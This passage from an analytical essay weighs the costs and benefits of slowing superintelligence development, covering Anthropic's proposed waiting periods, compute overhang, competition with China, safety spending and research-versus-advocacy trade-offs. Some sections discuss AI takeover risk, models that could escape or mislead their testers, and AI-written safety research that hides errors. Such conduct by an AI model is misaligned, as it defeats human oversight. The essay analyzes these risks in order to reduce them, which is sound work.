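| A government's, if it fears destruction by a rival | 1% | 9% |
| Living people's, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 19% |
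| Living people's, at today's death rate | 0.75% | 6% |

The last row corrects Bostrom's estimate. He gets 2.5% by dividing one by 40, the average number of years people have left. But he also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. The world's population is fairly young, so most people won't die for decades. Bostrom's simplification therefore makes a one-year delay look about three times as deadly as it would be, though it exaggerates less for longer delays.

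Critics in the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* expected people to quote the paper as a general argument for speed. Bostrom, apparently, replied there that he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people all things considered, though it may be one part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's position abhorrent. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Someone that pessimistic could accept Bostrom's model and still want a long delay, because if the risk starts at 95% and falls by 10% a year, the formula gives a wait of about 15 years.

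Commenters under the essay *Winning the power to lose* debated how to trade 0.1% of existential risk against a year's delay. A 0.1% risk of extinction equals about 8 million expected deaths among people now alive. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, a year's delay would allow up to 62 million, so on this measure the delay would be far worse than the risk. The reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* implies that avoiding the same 0.1% risk would be worth a delay of a million years, so the two sides could disagree about the trade even if they agreed on every forecast.

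### The price of a day

One forum estimate values a one-day delay at about $0.5 billion. It assumes a 10% chance that AI will kill all 10 billion people. Postponing this by a day would give each person a 10% chance of an extra day of life, for an expected total of a billion life-days, or 2.7 million years. The estimate converts this to dollars using what effective charities spend to save lives.

The arithmetic is right, but several steps are doubtful. The world has a little over 8 billion people, not 10 billion. A day's delay at one company doesn't postpone a catastrophe by a day if another company would cause it first. The $0.5 billion figure values a year of life at about $180, which is what it costs to save a year of life through a very good charity in a poor country. Health services in rich countries will often pay tens of thousands of dollars for one. At $50,000 per year of life, the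 same day's delay would be worth about $137 billion.

The estimate also leaves out the two largest effects. First, if the AI would have gone well, 170,000 people it might have saved die during a day's delay. Even after allowing for the 10% chance of catastrophe, this loss outweighs the 2.7 million years of life gained by postponing the catastrophe if each person would have lived at least 18 years longer. Second, the extra day could be used to make AI safer. If safety work cuts the 10% risk by a tenth each year, one day's work saves about 270,000 lives in expectation. At 40 years each, that is 11 million years of life, about four times the gain from postponement alone.

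### How much time Anthropic's proposals would buy

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that people could have done little with extra time in 2023, when others first called for a pause. Models then couldn't deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do both, so researchers can learn about dangerous AI by studying them. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

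For that to be true, safety work has to reduce the risk quickly. Two years of work would lower a 20% risk to 16% if it cut the risk by a tenth each year, and to 5% if it halved the risk each year.

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would include "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company can still use the new model for alignment, security and safety work during that time.

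Anthropic delayed the start of training for its latest AI model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

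Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says he can hardly find words for the offer of 14 days, in effect calling it woefully inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days, less than three months. The table applies his calculation to the proposed law and shows how much the added time would reduce the risk if it starts at 20%.

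| Wait after each model | Total over six models | Risk removed if it falls by 10% a year | Risk removed if it halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 0.5 points | 2.9 points |
| 60 days | 360 days | 2.0 points | 9.9 points |
| 90 days | 540 days | 2.9 points | 12.8 points |

The proposed law might therefore provide enough time by Amodei's own standard, since 360 to 540 days is about a year to a year and a half. Anthropic's voluntary rule would provide less than three months.

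Even these totals are generous, because Häggström assumes, in Anthropic's favour, that capabilities research stops completely during each wait. Researchers could instead carry on with the previous model. If today's model could build its successor in 10 days, and each new model worked twice as fast as the one before, six generations would take about 20 days with no waiting period. With a 14-day wait for each model, they would take 38 days. With a 60-day wait, today's model would build all six, which would take 60 days. The waits would therefore add only 18 and 40 days, far less than 84 and 360, though they would still serve their main purpose of stopping the process from getting faster and faster. A law meant to add a full year would also have to limit research with older models.

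Häggström also objects that Anthropic will adopt the longer wait only if its competitors do. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. He wants AI companies to stop unilaterally and explain why.

Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's plan but says that Amodei asserts, without explaining why, that companies can build AI safely. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise but, according to Mowshowitz, gives no reason to think it would find out in time. Mowshowitz also doubts that risk reports and audits will have much effect, since a company could write a report that satisfied the law and hid the problem. He says that AI companies haven't given outside evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Each of these problems would make a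 delay less valuable. A company that doesn't know what would convince it to stop may reach the end of the 90 days with some worrying results and go ahead anyway.

### How a delay could backfire

#### Compute overhang

If companies keep buying chips during a pause, they can use them all when it ends. The compute in frontier training runs has been growing about 4.5 times a year, so after a year's pause a developer might jump straight to a run 4.5 times as large. The jump would be about 45% after a 90-day pause and 6% after a 14-day pause. During Anthropic's waiting period, the company can still use its chips to serve customers or do safety research.

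An overhang can also cancel the delay. Suppose that dangerous models are two years away and governments halt training for a year. If developers catch up with the old trend within a year of restarting, the dangerous models will arrive on the original date, and people will have had less experience with the weaker models that come before them. McAleese also worries that cheap, plentiful hardware would let more organisations build superintelligence, including small teams with no safety staff. In Bostrom's most extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, when nobody can control them.

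Governments could reduce the overhang by slowing the growth of computing power during the pause, or by limiting how much larger each new training run can be when it ends. A long pause would probably also discourage investors from buying chips that nobody could use for training. The overhang is therefore a good argument against a long, sudden halt that ends all at once, but a weak one against waits of a few weeks.

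#### Losing the lead over China

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to Epoch figures cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Much of their progress depends on following American companies, for instance by training on the outputs of American models (distillation). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the difference in computing power alone would put China about 13 months behind.

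An American company might be able to reach a capability today that its Chinese rivals could reach in seven months. If the company took six months longer, its rivals would have nothing to copy in the meantime and would need about 13 months on their own, so the gap would still be seven months. A 12-month delay would cut the gap to one month, and an 18-month delay would put China five months ahead. On Häggström's count, a 60-day wait for each of six generations would add up to about 12 months, and a 90-day wait to about 18.

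So the US could probably accept a delay of Anthropic's six weeks, and perhaps half a year, without China's agreement. Much longer delays would be risky. This calculation leaves out Chinese companies' ability to speed up their own research with AI, which would shorten the 13 months. It also leaves out models that American companies keep to themselves before release, which ChinaTalk's author thinks add about two months to their real lead. The author expects limits on American companies' computing power or research methods to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Mowshowitz is even more confident that the US could manage the risk. Amodei wants to maintain export controls on chips while American companies slow down, which would help preserve the US lead during the delay.

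#### Handing the race to someone less careful

A company that waits alone may let a more reckless one build superintelligence first. Suppose Anthropic's superintelligence would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's would have a 20% chance. If a six-week delay makes the rival five percentage points more likely to win, it adds half a point to the overall risk. Six weeks of safety work would lower Anthropic's own risk by about 0.1 points if that risk falls by a tenth each year, or by almost 0.8 points if it halves each year, but this reduction counts only if Anthropic wins. The delay therefore raises the overall risk in the first case, and lowers it in the second only if Anthropic still has at least about a 65% chance of winning afterwards.

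Every company can make this argument, and each is likely to think its rivals are the careless ones. Amodei's longer waiting period would avoid the problem within the US, because it would bind all frontier developers at once. But Bostrom warns that rules can push work abroad, underground or into military projects with less oversight. An exemption for national security would be especially risky, since it might move the most dangerous research to where outsiders could see the least of it.

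#### Wasting the time

Developers could also gain time and do little with it. Bostrom worries about "safety theater", in which companies fill in forms instead of reducing risk. Anthropic's 18,000 security fixes show that its staff did some work in the six weeks, but the count is little guide to how serious the problems were. Tech Trenches points out that no outsider can check when the company originally planned to start training, and that Anthropic released new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November as usual. It accepts that the company probably did move the date, since Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing, where a false statement could bring legal trouble.

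It would help to make the end of a delay depend on test results. Bostrom models a simple test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe would pass two such tests only 4% of the time, while one with a 5% risk would pass both 90% of the time. A developer that waits for two passes would therefore launch safe systems quickly and hold back most of the terrible ones. But a system with a 10% risk would pass both tests 81% of the time, and one with a 20% risk would pass both 64% of the time, so two passes are poor evidence that the risk is as low as 10%. The test is also useless if the developer launches after a failure.

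### Why the same delay may be worth more later

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers first have AI capable enough to be dangerous. Before then, researchers have to study weaker models and guess which findings will carry over. Afterwards they can test the actual system, watch how it fails and use it to help with the research. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress. After that, the easy problems run out and another year of waiting improves safety less.

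If he is right, the last column of the table of waiting periods is more accurate for that stage, and the column before it for today. If the risk starts at 20%, a three-month delay would reduce it by about half a percentage point now and by more than three points later. A late delay also loses less to compute overhang, because developers can't catch up before the dangerous system exists. Bostrom adds that if a pause comes too early and people decide it was pointless, they may refuse to pause again when it would help.

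This is why Wiblin and Christiano also put so much weight on having time to check models near human level. But that would be a hard time to stop. Competition would be at its fiercest, and Bostrom thinks near-human AI could itself make the world more dangerous by spreading the ability to make bioweapons or by raising the risk of war. A model might already be able to escape or mislead its testers. It's also possible that nobody will recognise this stage when it comes, so developers can't rely on waiting until then to slow down. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei's plan is to slow to 85.

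A cautious planner might therefore slow down somewhat now and prepare to slow down much more later. In August, Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* argued that the US should build the ability to pace AI while the need for it is still uncertain, choosing measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. Employees of frontier AI companies likewise asked for "the option to buy time", but not for an immediate slowdown, in an open letter reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

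Bostrom advises moving quickly towards highly capable AI, then being ready to pause before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In several of his scenarios, the best plan is to speed up the first stage, because each year of waiting for the safety gains means more deaths. But in his model, a decision-maker can simply choose to pause when the time comes. In practice, governments must first put in place inspectors, legal powers and ways to verify what rivals are doing. If that takes two years, reaching highly capable AI a year sooner could mean getting there before governments are able to pause.

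## Does a little more safety or governance work still change the outcome, and which kind?

Extra time makes AI safer only if people use it well. A government with another billion dollars to spend, or a graduate choosing a career, therefore needs to know how much the outcome would change with more safety or governance work. Nobody has measured this, and two assumptions that both seem reasonable give answers that differ by a factor of about 100,000.

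### What a government should be willing to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit deaths from a virus with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI is at least that high. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

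In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for about ten years, and then AI either kills everyone or doesn't. If they spend a total of *X* years' worth of GDP on safety, the risk is:

$$\delta(X)=\delta_0\left[(1-\varphi)+\varphi(1-\xi)^X\right]$$

Here *δ*₀ is the risk if they spend nothing, *φ* is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and *ξ* is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove. In Jones's baseline, *δ*₀ is 1%, and *φ* and *ξ* are both one half. Spending one year's GDP then lowers the risk to 0.75%, and spending a second year's lowers it to about 0.63%.

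With these values, Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year. He also ran 10 million simulations with other values, including risks from zero to 2%. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile in 65% of them, and spending nothing was best in 33%, so a small amount was almost never best. Spending nothing is best when the risk is low or money does little to reduce it. Lowering the baseline risk to 0.1%, or making spending only a fifth as effective, would be enough to bring the best amount to zero. These results ignore future generations. Counting one future generation as large as today's population raises the baseline figure from 15.8% to 29.5%.

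These figures are probably too high, because Jones's March 2025 draft appears to count the benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of its cost. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years uses up about 1.6 years of income and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values a life at about 180 years of average consumption, so that reduction is worth only 0.6 years of consumption. If one counts all ten years of cost, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero. But Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the best amount in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year.

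Jones also counts only the lives of the people who pay, although extinction would kill everyone. On his baseline assumptions, the first billion dollars would prevent about 40 expected deaths in the United States, at a cost of $25 million each. Counting deaths worldwide, it would prevent about 1,000, at $1 million each. The first billion would be worth spending for an American government that valued a foreign life at even a fifth of an American one.

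One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion, nearly three times what Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost in an average year. Current safety spending is certainly far lower, but there is no reliable total because AI companies rarely publish what they spend. Government budgets give some idea of the scale. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) want Congress to give CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models, at least $84 million a year, or about 1/3,500 of that $290 billion. *Radical Optionality* estimates that the British equivalent gets roughly ten times as much funding as CAISI does.

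### What one more person adds

Suppose that each doubling of the number of people working on AI safety cuts the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points. If *N* people already do this work, one more cuts the risk by this many points:

$$2\log_2\frac{N+1}{N}\approx\frac{2.9}{N}$$

In a field of 1,000 people, that comes to about 0.003 percentage points, and 0.003% of the world's population is about 240,000 people. If the field has 10,000 people, the newcomer adds a tenth as much. If there is a 50% chance that safety work has no effect at all, the expected benefit halves, and if it certainly has no effect, the benefit is zero whatever the size of the field. McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 500 people worked on AI safety governance, which suggests the whole field was closer to 1,000 than to 10,000.

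The example assumes that the newcomer is as good as everyone else and takes a job that would otherwise stay empty. If the employer would have hired someone almost as good, most of the 0.003 points disappears.

If the newcomer costs $2 million over ten years, Jones's baseline curve implies that this money cuts the risk by about 0.00000002 points, roughly 100,000 times less than the doubling rule implies. Jones designed his curve for spending on the scale of a whole economy, so it is a poor guide to a field as small as AI safety. The doubling rule assumes that going from one person to two achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so it may overstate what a newcomer adds to a small field. Small fields do often have important, inexpensive work left to do, but nobody knows how long that lasts in AI safety.

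### Early work and late work

A year of work can also achieve more at one time than another. Toby Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* examines why. People working shortly before a danger arrives know more about it, so they waste less effort on problems that never arise. But early work can set the direction of a field while it is still easy to change, and can build capacity by recruiting and training others. Some research also has to happen in sequence. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, hiring ten times as many people in the final year won't replace ten years of steady work.

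Ord's reasoning suggests choosing work according to how much time is left before transformative AI. Someone who expects it in 20 years should mostly train researchers and build institutions now, and leave detailed safety tests until people know what the systems look like. Someone who expects it in two years should work on the systems that already exist.

One simple model applies a similar trade-off to a donor's money. Each decade, the donor decides how much to spend on safety research and how much to invest. If donors haven't funded enough research by the time AGI arrives, everyone dies. Otherwise, the donor can spend whatever is left on other good things. With a median forecast of AGI around 2050, the donor should spend at most about 3% of the money a year. That figure rises to 5% if the median is only ten years away. If the median is a century away, the donor should spend nothing for the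 first 50 years.

Shorter timelines justify faster spending, but the increase is surprisingly small, partly because the donor in the model wants money left over after AGI arrives. In an earlier version, leftover money had no value and the best spending rate was much higher. Both versions assume that money turns into research instantly, which makes waiting look safer than it is. The model also allows spending decisions only once a decade, so it is little use to a donor who expects superhuman AI researchers next year.

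### If AI can do the research

In August 2026, Anthropic tested whether AI agents could do safety research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), its researchers gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 one known failure at a time and asked them to find a training method that would fix it. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks, in which a user talks a model out of its safeguards. The agents tried a method, measured the result and looked for a better one. After six hours, their methods beat the best human ideas on average.

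Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap in safety, while human researchers closed 20%. The best fixes also worked on tests that the agents hadn't seen, in long simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they didn't make the models less capable. In a second experiment, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples, and it scored close to the released model on the ten failures. Published training methods for open models use 100 to 1,000 times as much data.

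This is impressive, although Anthropic was testing its own models and measured only ten failures. Each failure also came with a score that the agents could try to raise. A form of deception that nobody has noticed has no score, so people still had to discover the problems and decide how to measure them. Some evidence suggests that AI can do more open-ended work, although it also comes from a problem with a measurable result. Fist, Khan and colleagues describe another experiment in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement on an open problem in AI safety, while two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar time.

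*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason to worry even if the AI systems doing alignment research are honest. Many tasks in this research have no clear right answer and are hard to check. AI systems could therefore produce a convincing safety case for the next model that contains serious errors, which neither people nor other AI systems notice. The company would then go ahead with confidence, whereas it would know it had to stop if the research had obviously failed.

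AI makes some human work much less valuable and may make other work more valuable. Suppose people spend eight weeks of a ten-week safety project on experiments and two on choosing the question and checking the answer. If AI does the experiments 20 times as fast, the project takes 2.4 weeks. An extra person who could halve the two weeks of human work would then shorten the project by over 40%, compared with 10% before. If AI later learned to do that work reliably too, the extra person would add almost nothing.

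For someone starting in safety research today, looking for unknown failures or for ways to catch errors in AI-written research is probably more useful than spending years on fixes for well-known failures. Companies need the first two kinds of work before they can safely rely on AI for the rest.

### Should people act as if time is short?

Some people who doubt that time is short still think they should act as if it were. If companies fully automate AI research in 2027, few people will have worked on the dangers, so each person's work will matter more. It is also fairly clear which companies and methods will be involved. If automation takes another 20 years, governments and thousands of other researchers will have joined in, and one person's early work will matter less.

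Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts much of this but argues that it leaves out how good the future would be afterwards. Preventing an AI takeover is worth:

$$\text{fall in takeover risk} \times \text{value of the future without a takeover}$$

The two researchers behind the estimates compared futures in which companies fully automate AI research in 2027, 2035 and 2045. One judged that the 2035 future would be 29% more valuable than the 2027 one if people avoid a takeover, and the other put the figure at 54%. Both judged it at least 58% more valuable than the 2045 one. They thought very fast progress in 2027 would make it easier for a small group to seize power, and that China would be more likely to lead by 2045. By these estimates, focusing on 2027 makes sense only if a person could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% or 54% more in that future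 than in the 2035 one.

This is a rough note, as Forethought says, and its formula is more useful than its numbers. One researcher's estimates of the value of the future are four to five times the other's in the 2027 and 2035 cases. Both also say they might have ranked the three dates differently on another day.

Extra years also let people build up resources. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would be between 2.4 and 7.5 times as large after nine years. This growth helps donors more than experienced researchers, because a short timeline leaves little time to hire people or start organisations. Forethought suggests that people who can work on takeover risk immediately should concentrate on short timelines, and that donors should focus on timelines closer to 2035. It tentatively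 suggests that people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, should focus on timelines of ten years or more. Their work helps only if there is no AI takeover, and a takeover seems less likely with more time to prepare.

Such choices can be close. Suppose a graduate can start work on AI policy now or first take a two-year degree that would make her 40% more effective. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the important decisions will be over in four years and a 60% chance that they will take 12. Each unit in the table is one year of her work without the degree.

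| What she assumes | Start now | Take the degree |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of work counts the same | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| Work counts three times as much in the short future | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| As above, but the long future is 40% more valuable | 14.9 | 15.1 |

If she acted as if she had four years, she would turn down the degree at once. When she weighs both futures, the answer changes twice and the difference is never large. Her choice should probably depend on more ordinary things, such as whether she has a good job offer.

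She should also ask how much of her work would still be useful if she guessed wrong about when transformative AI will arrive. Forethought points out that research aimed at short timelines trains people who can later work on other problems. Work aimed at longer timelines is often harder to postpone. For example, a politician who might hold high office in 2040 may need support in a state election now.

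### Is there anything to lose by trying?

A related argument is that people should assume it isn't too late, because if it is, they lose nothing by trying. This is partly right. Someone choosing between two AI policies can ignore the futures in which neither could work, since those futures don't affect which policy is better.

But trying does have a cost, because the money could extend lives elsewhere. At the charity price mentioned earlier, about $180 for each extra year of life, a $1 million donation buys about 5,600 years. To do as much good, the same donation to AI safety would have to cut the risk of extinction by about one in 60 million, counting only people alive today and giving each of them 40 more years. If there is a 90% chance that it is too late, the donation would have to cut the risk by one in 6 million in the futures where it can still help. The doubling rule implies that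 $2 million cuts the risk by one in 35,000, which is far more than needed, but Jones's baseline implies that $1 million cuts it by only about one in 8 billion. Whether the wager is worth making therefore depends on which estimate is closer to the truth.

A policy that arrives in time to improve the outcome could also make it worse. Suppose a hasty law has a 10% chance of arriving in time to matter. If it does, it has a 45% chance of raising the probability of a good outcome by one percentage point and a 55% chance of lowering it by the same amount. The expected effect is a loss of 0.01 percentage points, and the 90% chance that the law changes nothing doesn't turn that loss into a gain.

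### More research or more persuasion?

Some campaigners think the field already knows enough to act and that the main obstacle is a lack of political will. The head of one think tank makes this case, though he admits an interest because his organisation lobbies policymakers about AI risk. He cites an assessment by the non-profit SaferAI that gives the best-rated AI company, Anthropic, 35% for its risk management. A company that adopted every good practice already used in the industry would score 59%. On this view, getting companies to use existing safety methods is more useful than writing another paper about new ones.

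He also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance and found that under 1% discussed existential risk. A reader of his argument found that about 7% raised broader concerns about losing control of AI. These figures show that few organisations put the subject in writing, though some that left it out may take it seriously and prefer to talk about something less alarming.

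Ryan Greenblatt has tried to estimate how much greater political will would reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He puts the risk at about 45% if the world makes roughly today's effort and about 19% if it agrees to a strong international slowdown. His earlier figure for the second case was 7%. Even a reduction to 19% would be very large, but it would require a worldwide change in policy, and one more lobbyist will bring about only a tiny part of that reduction.

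By one estimate, the United States has about 200 people doing research on AI governance and 56 doing advocacy, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The author of that estimate ran an advocacy group. Whether the ratio is wrong depends on how much each kind of work contributes. Suppose that progress depends on both, and that neither is any use without the other:

$$\text{progress} = R^{a} \times A^{1-a}$$

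*R* is the number of researchers, *A* is the number of advocates, and *a* is the weight on research. If research and advocacy matter equally (*a* = 1/2), moving ten people from research to advocacy increases progress by about 6%, and the best mix is one researcher per advocate. If research matters three times as much, the best mix is three researchers per advocate, which is close to the current mix. We can't tell from the number of people in each group which weight is correct.

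The argument for advocacy also dates from before the Hugging Face attack, and its author doubted that a convincing enough warning shot would come in time. The attack seems to have moved Congress more than years of meetings had. That weakens the case for hiring many more advocates to tell legislators that AI could be dangerous, because more legislators have now heard it. But many of them still can't say what they want a law to do, and the president still opposes binding rules. An advocate who knows a hesitant Republican senator may now help more than another researcher, while one who visits offices that already support a bill may add very little.

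One conversation is also unlikely to do much. In a US canvassing study, a ten-minute doorstep conversation shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. A minister's adviser with 20 other priorities may be harder to persuade. Advocates therefore need to keep coming back, so their work takes longer to have an effect than a single meeting.

### Policies that keep options open

*Radical Optionality* proposes that governments build up their ability to regulate AI now, without waiting for certainty, but avoid heavy rules for the moment. It assumes that transformative AI may come within ten years, that nobody yet knows which dangers it will bring, that governments will eventually have to oversee it, and that they need years to prepare. It therefore recommends that they hire experts, test models, collect information from companies and protect whistleblowers.

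Some of this would take companies very little effort. *Radical Optionality* estimates that the reporting rule proposed under Biden's executive order would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The rule still ended with the order, so being easy to comply with doesn't by itself protect a policy.

The essay goes further and argues that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, because even a 5% chance of helping with something this important would justify the money. That reasoning supports almost any project with a small chance of success, so it doesn't help an official choose between them. Skilled staff and legislators' time are also much scarcer than money, and a useless report takes up time an expert could have used to test a model.

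Fist, Khan and colleagues try to be more selective in their report, published by the Institute for Progress. Its 23 measures include a consortium to develop ways of checking what AI developers are doing, and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify how it is used. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a threshold for dangerous automated research. If a company crossed this threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety work or useful products.

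Some of the 23 measures keep options open better than others. The report also recommends that the United States build more power plants and data centres to keep its lead over China. A larger lead would give American companies more room to slow down, but more computing power could also bring dangerous systems sooner. Someone who thinks time is the scarcest resource might therefore support the work on verification and oppose the new data centres.

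The table shows rough lead times for several kinds of work, and how useful each would be if companies fully automated AI research in 2027 versus much later.

| Kind of work | Time before it has much effect | If automation comes in 2027 | If it comes in 2035 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for using existing safety methods | Weeks to months | Very useful | Mostly out of date |
| Fixes for known alignment failures | Weeks to months | Useful, though AI can do much of it | AI will probably do nearly all of it |
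| Finding new failures and checking AI's research | Months to years | Useful if it starts now | Useful |
| Government staff to test models | One to three years | Only partly ready | Useful |
| Ways to verify an international deal | Several years | Probably too late | Could make a treaty possible |
| Safety research in China | Several years | Little use | Very useful if China leads |
| Outreach to school pupils | Five to 15 years | Almost no use | Useful |

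Research into new failures and staff to run tests look like the safest choices for someone who is very unsure about timing, because neither depends on getting the date right. Neither is the best choice under every forecast.

A more basic objection is that nobody can know how any policy adopted today will affect transformative AI. Past cases give this some support, because some policies have missed their targets or would have. *Radical Optionality* recalls that Congress passed a law on home audio recording in 1992, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek had built a leading model on top of a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An effort can also do the opposite of what its supporters want. OpenAI's founders started the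 company in 2015 partly because they worried about the dangers of AI, and it later set off the race that many safety researchers now want to slow.

Some policies have more predictable effects than others, even though distant effects are uncertain. Nobody can say whether a subsidy for AI research in 2026 will make the world safer in 2040. It is much easier to predict that an engineer is more likely to report a dangerous model if she can't lose her job for it, and that officials can do more if they hear about the model. If people had no idea whether a policy would help or harm, its expected value would be zero before costs, and they should spend the money on something else.

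Those officials might still respond badly. *Radical Optionality* leaves broader emergency powers off its list because a government could use them against its opponents. It also favors rules that an agency can update, which have a similar drawback. A regulator could have changed SB 1047's cost threshold much faster than a legislature could, but voters can't remove a regulator who changes it for the wrong reasons.
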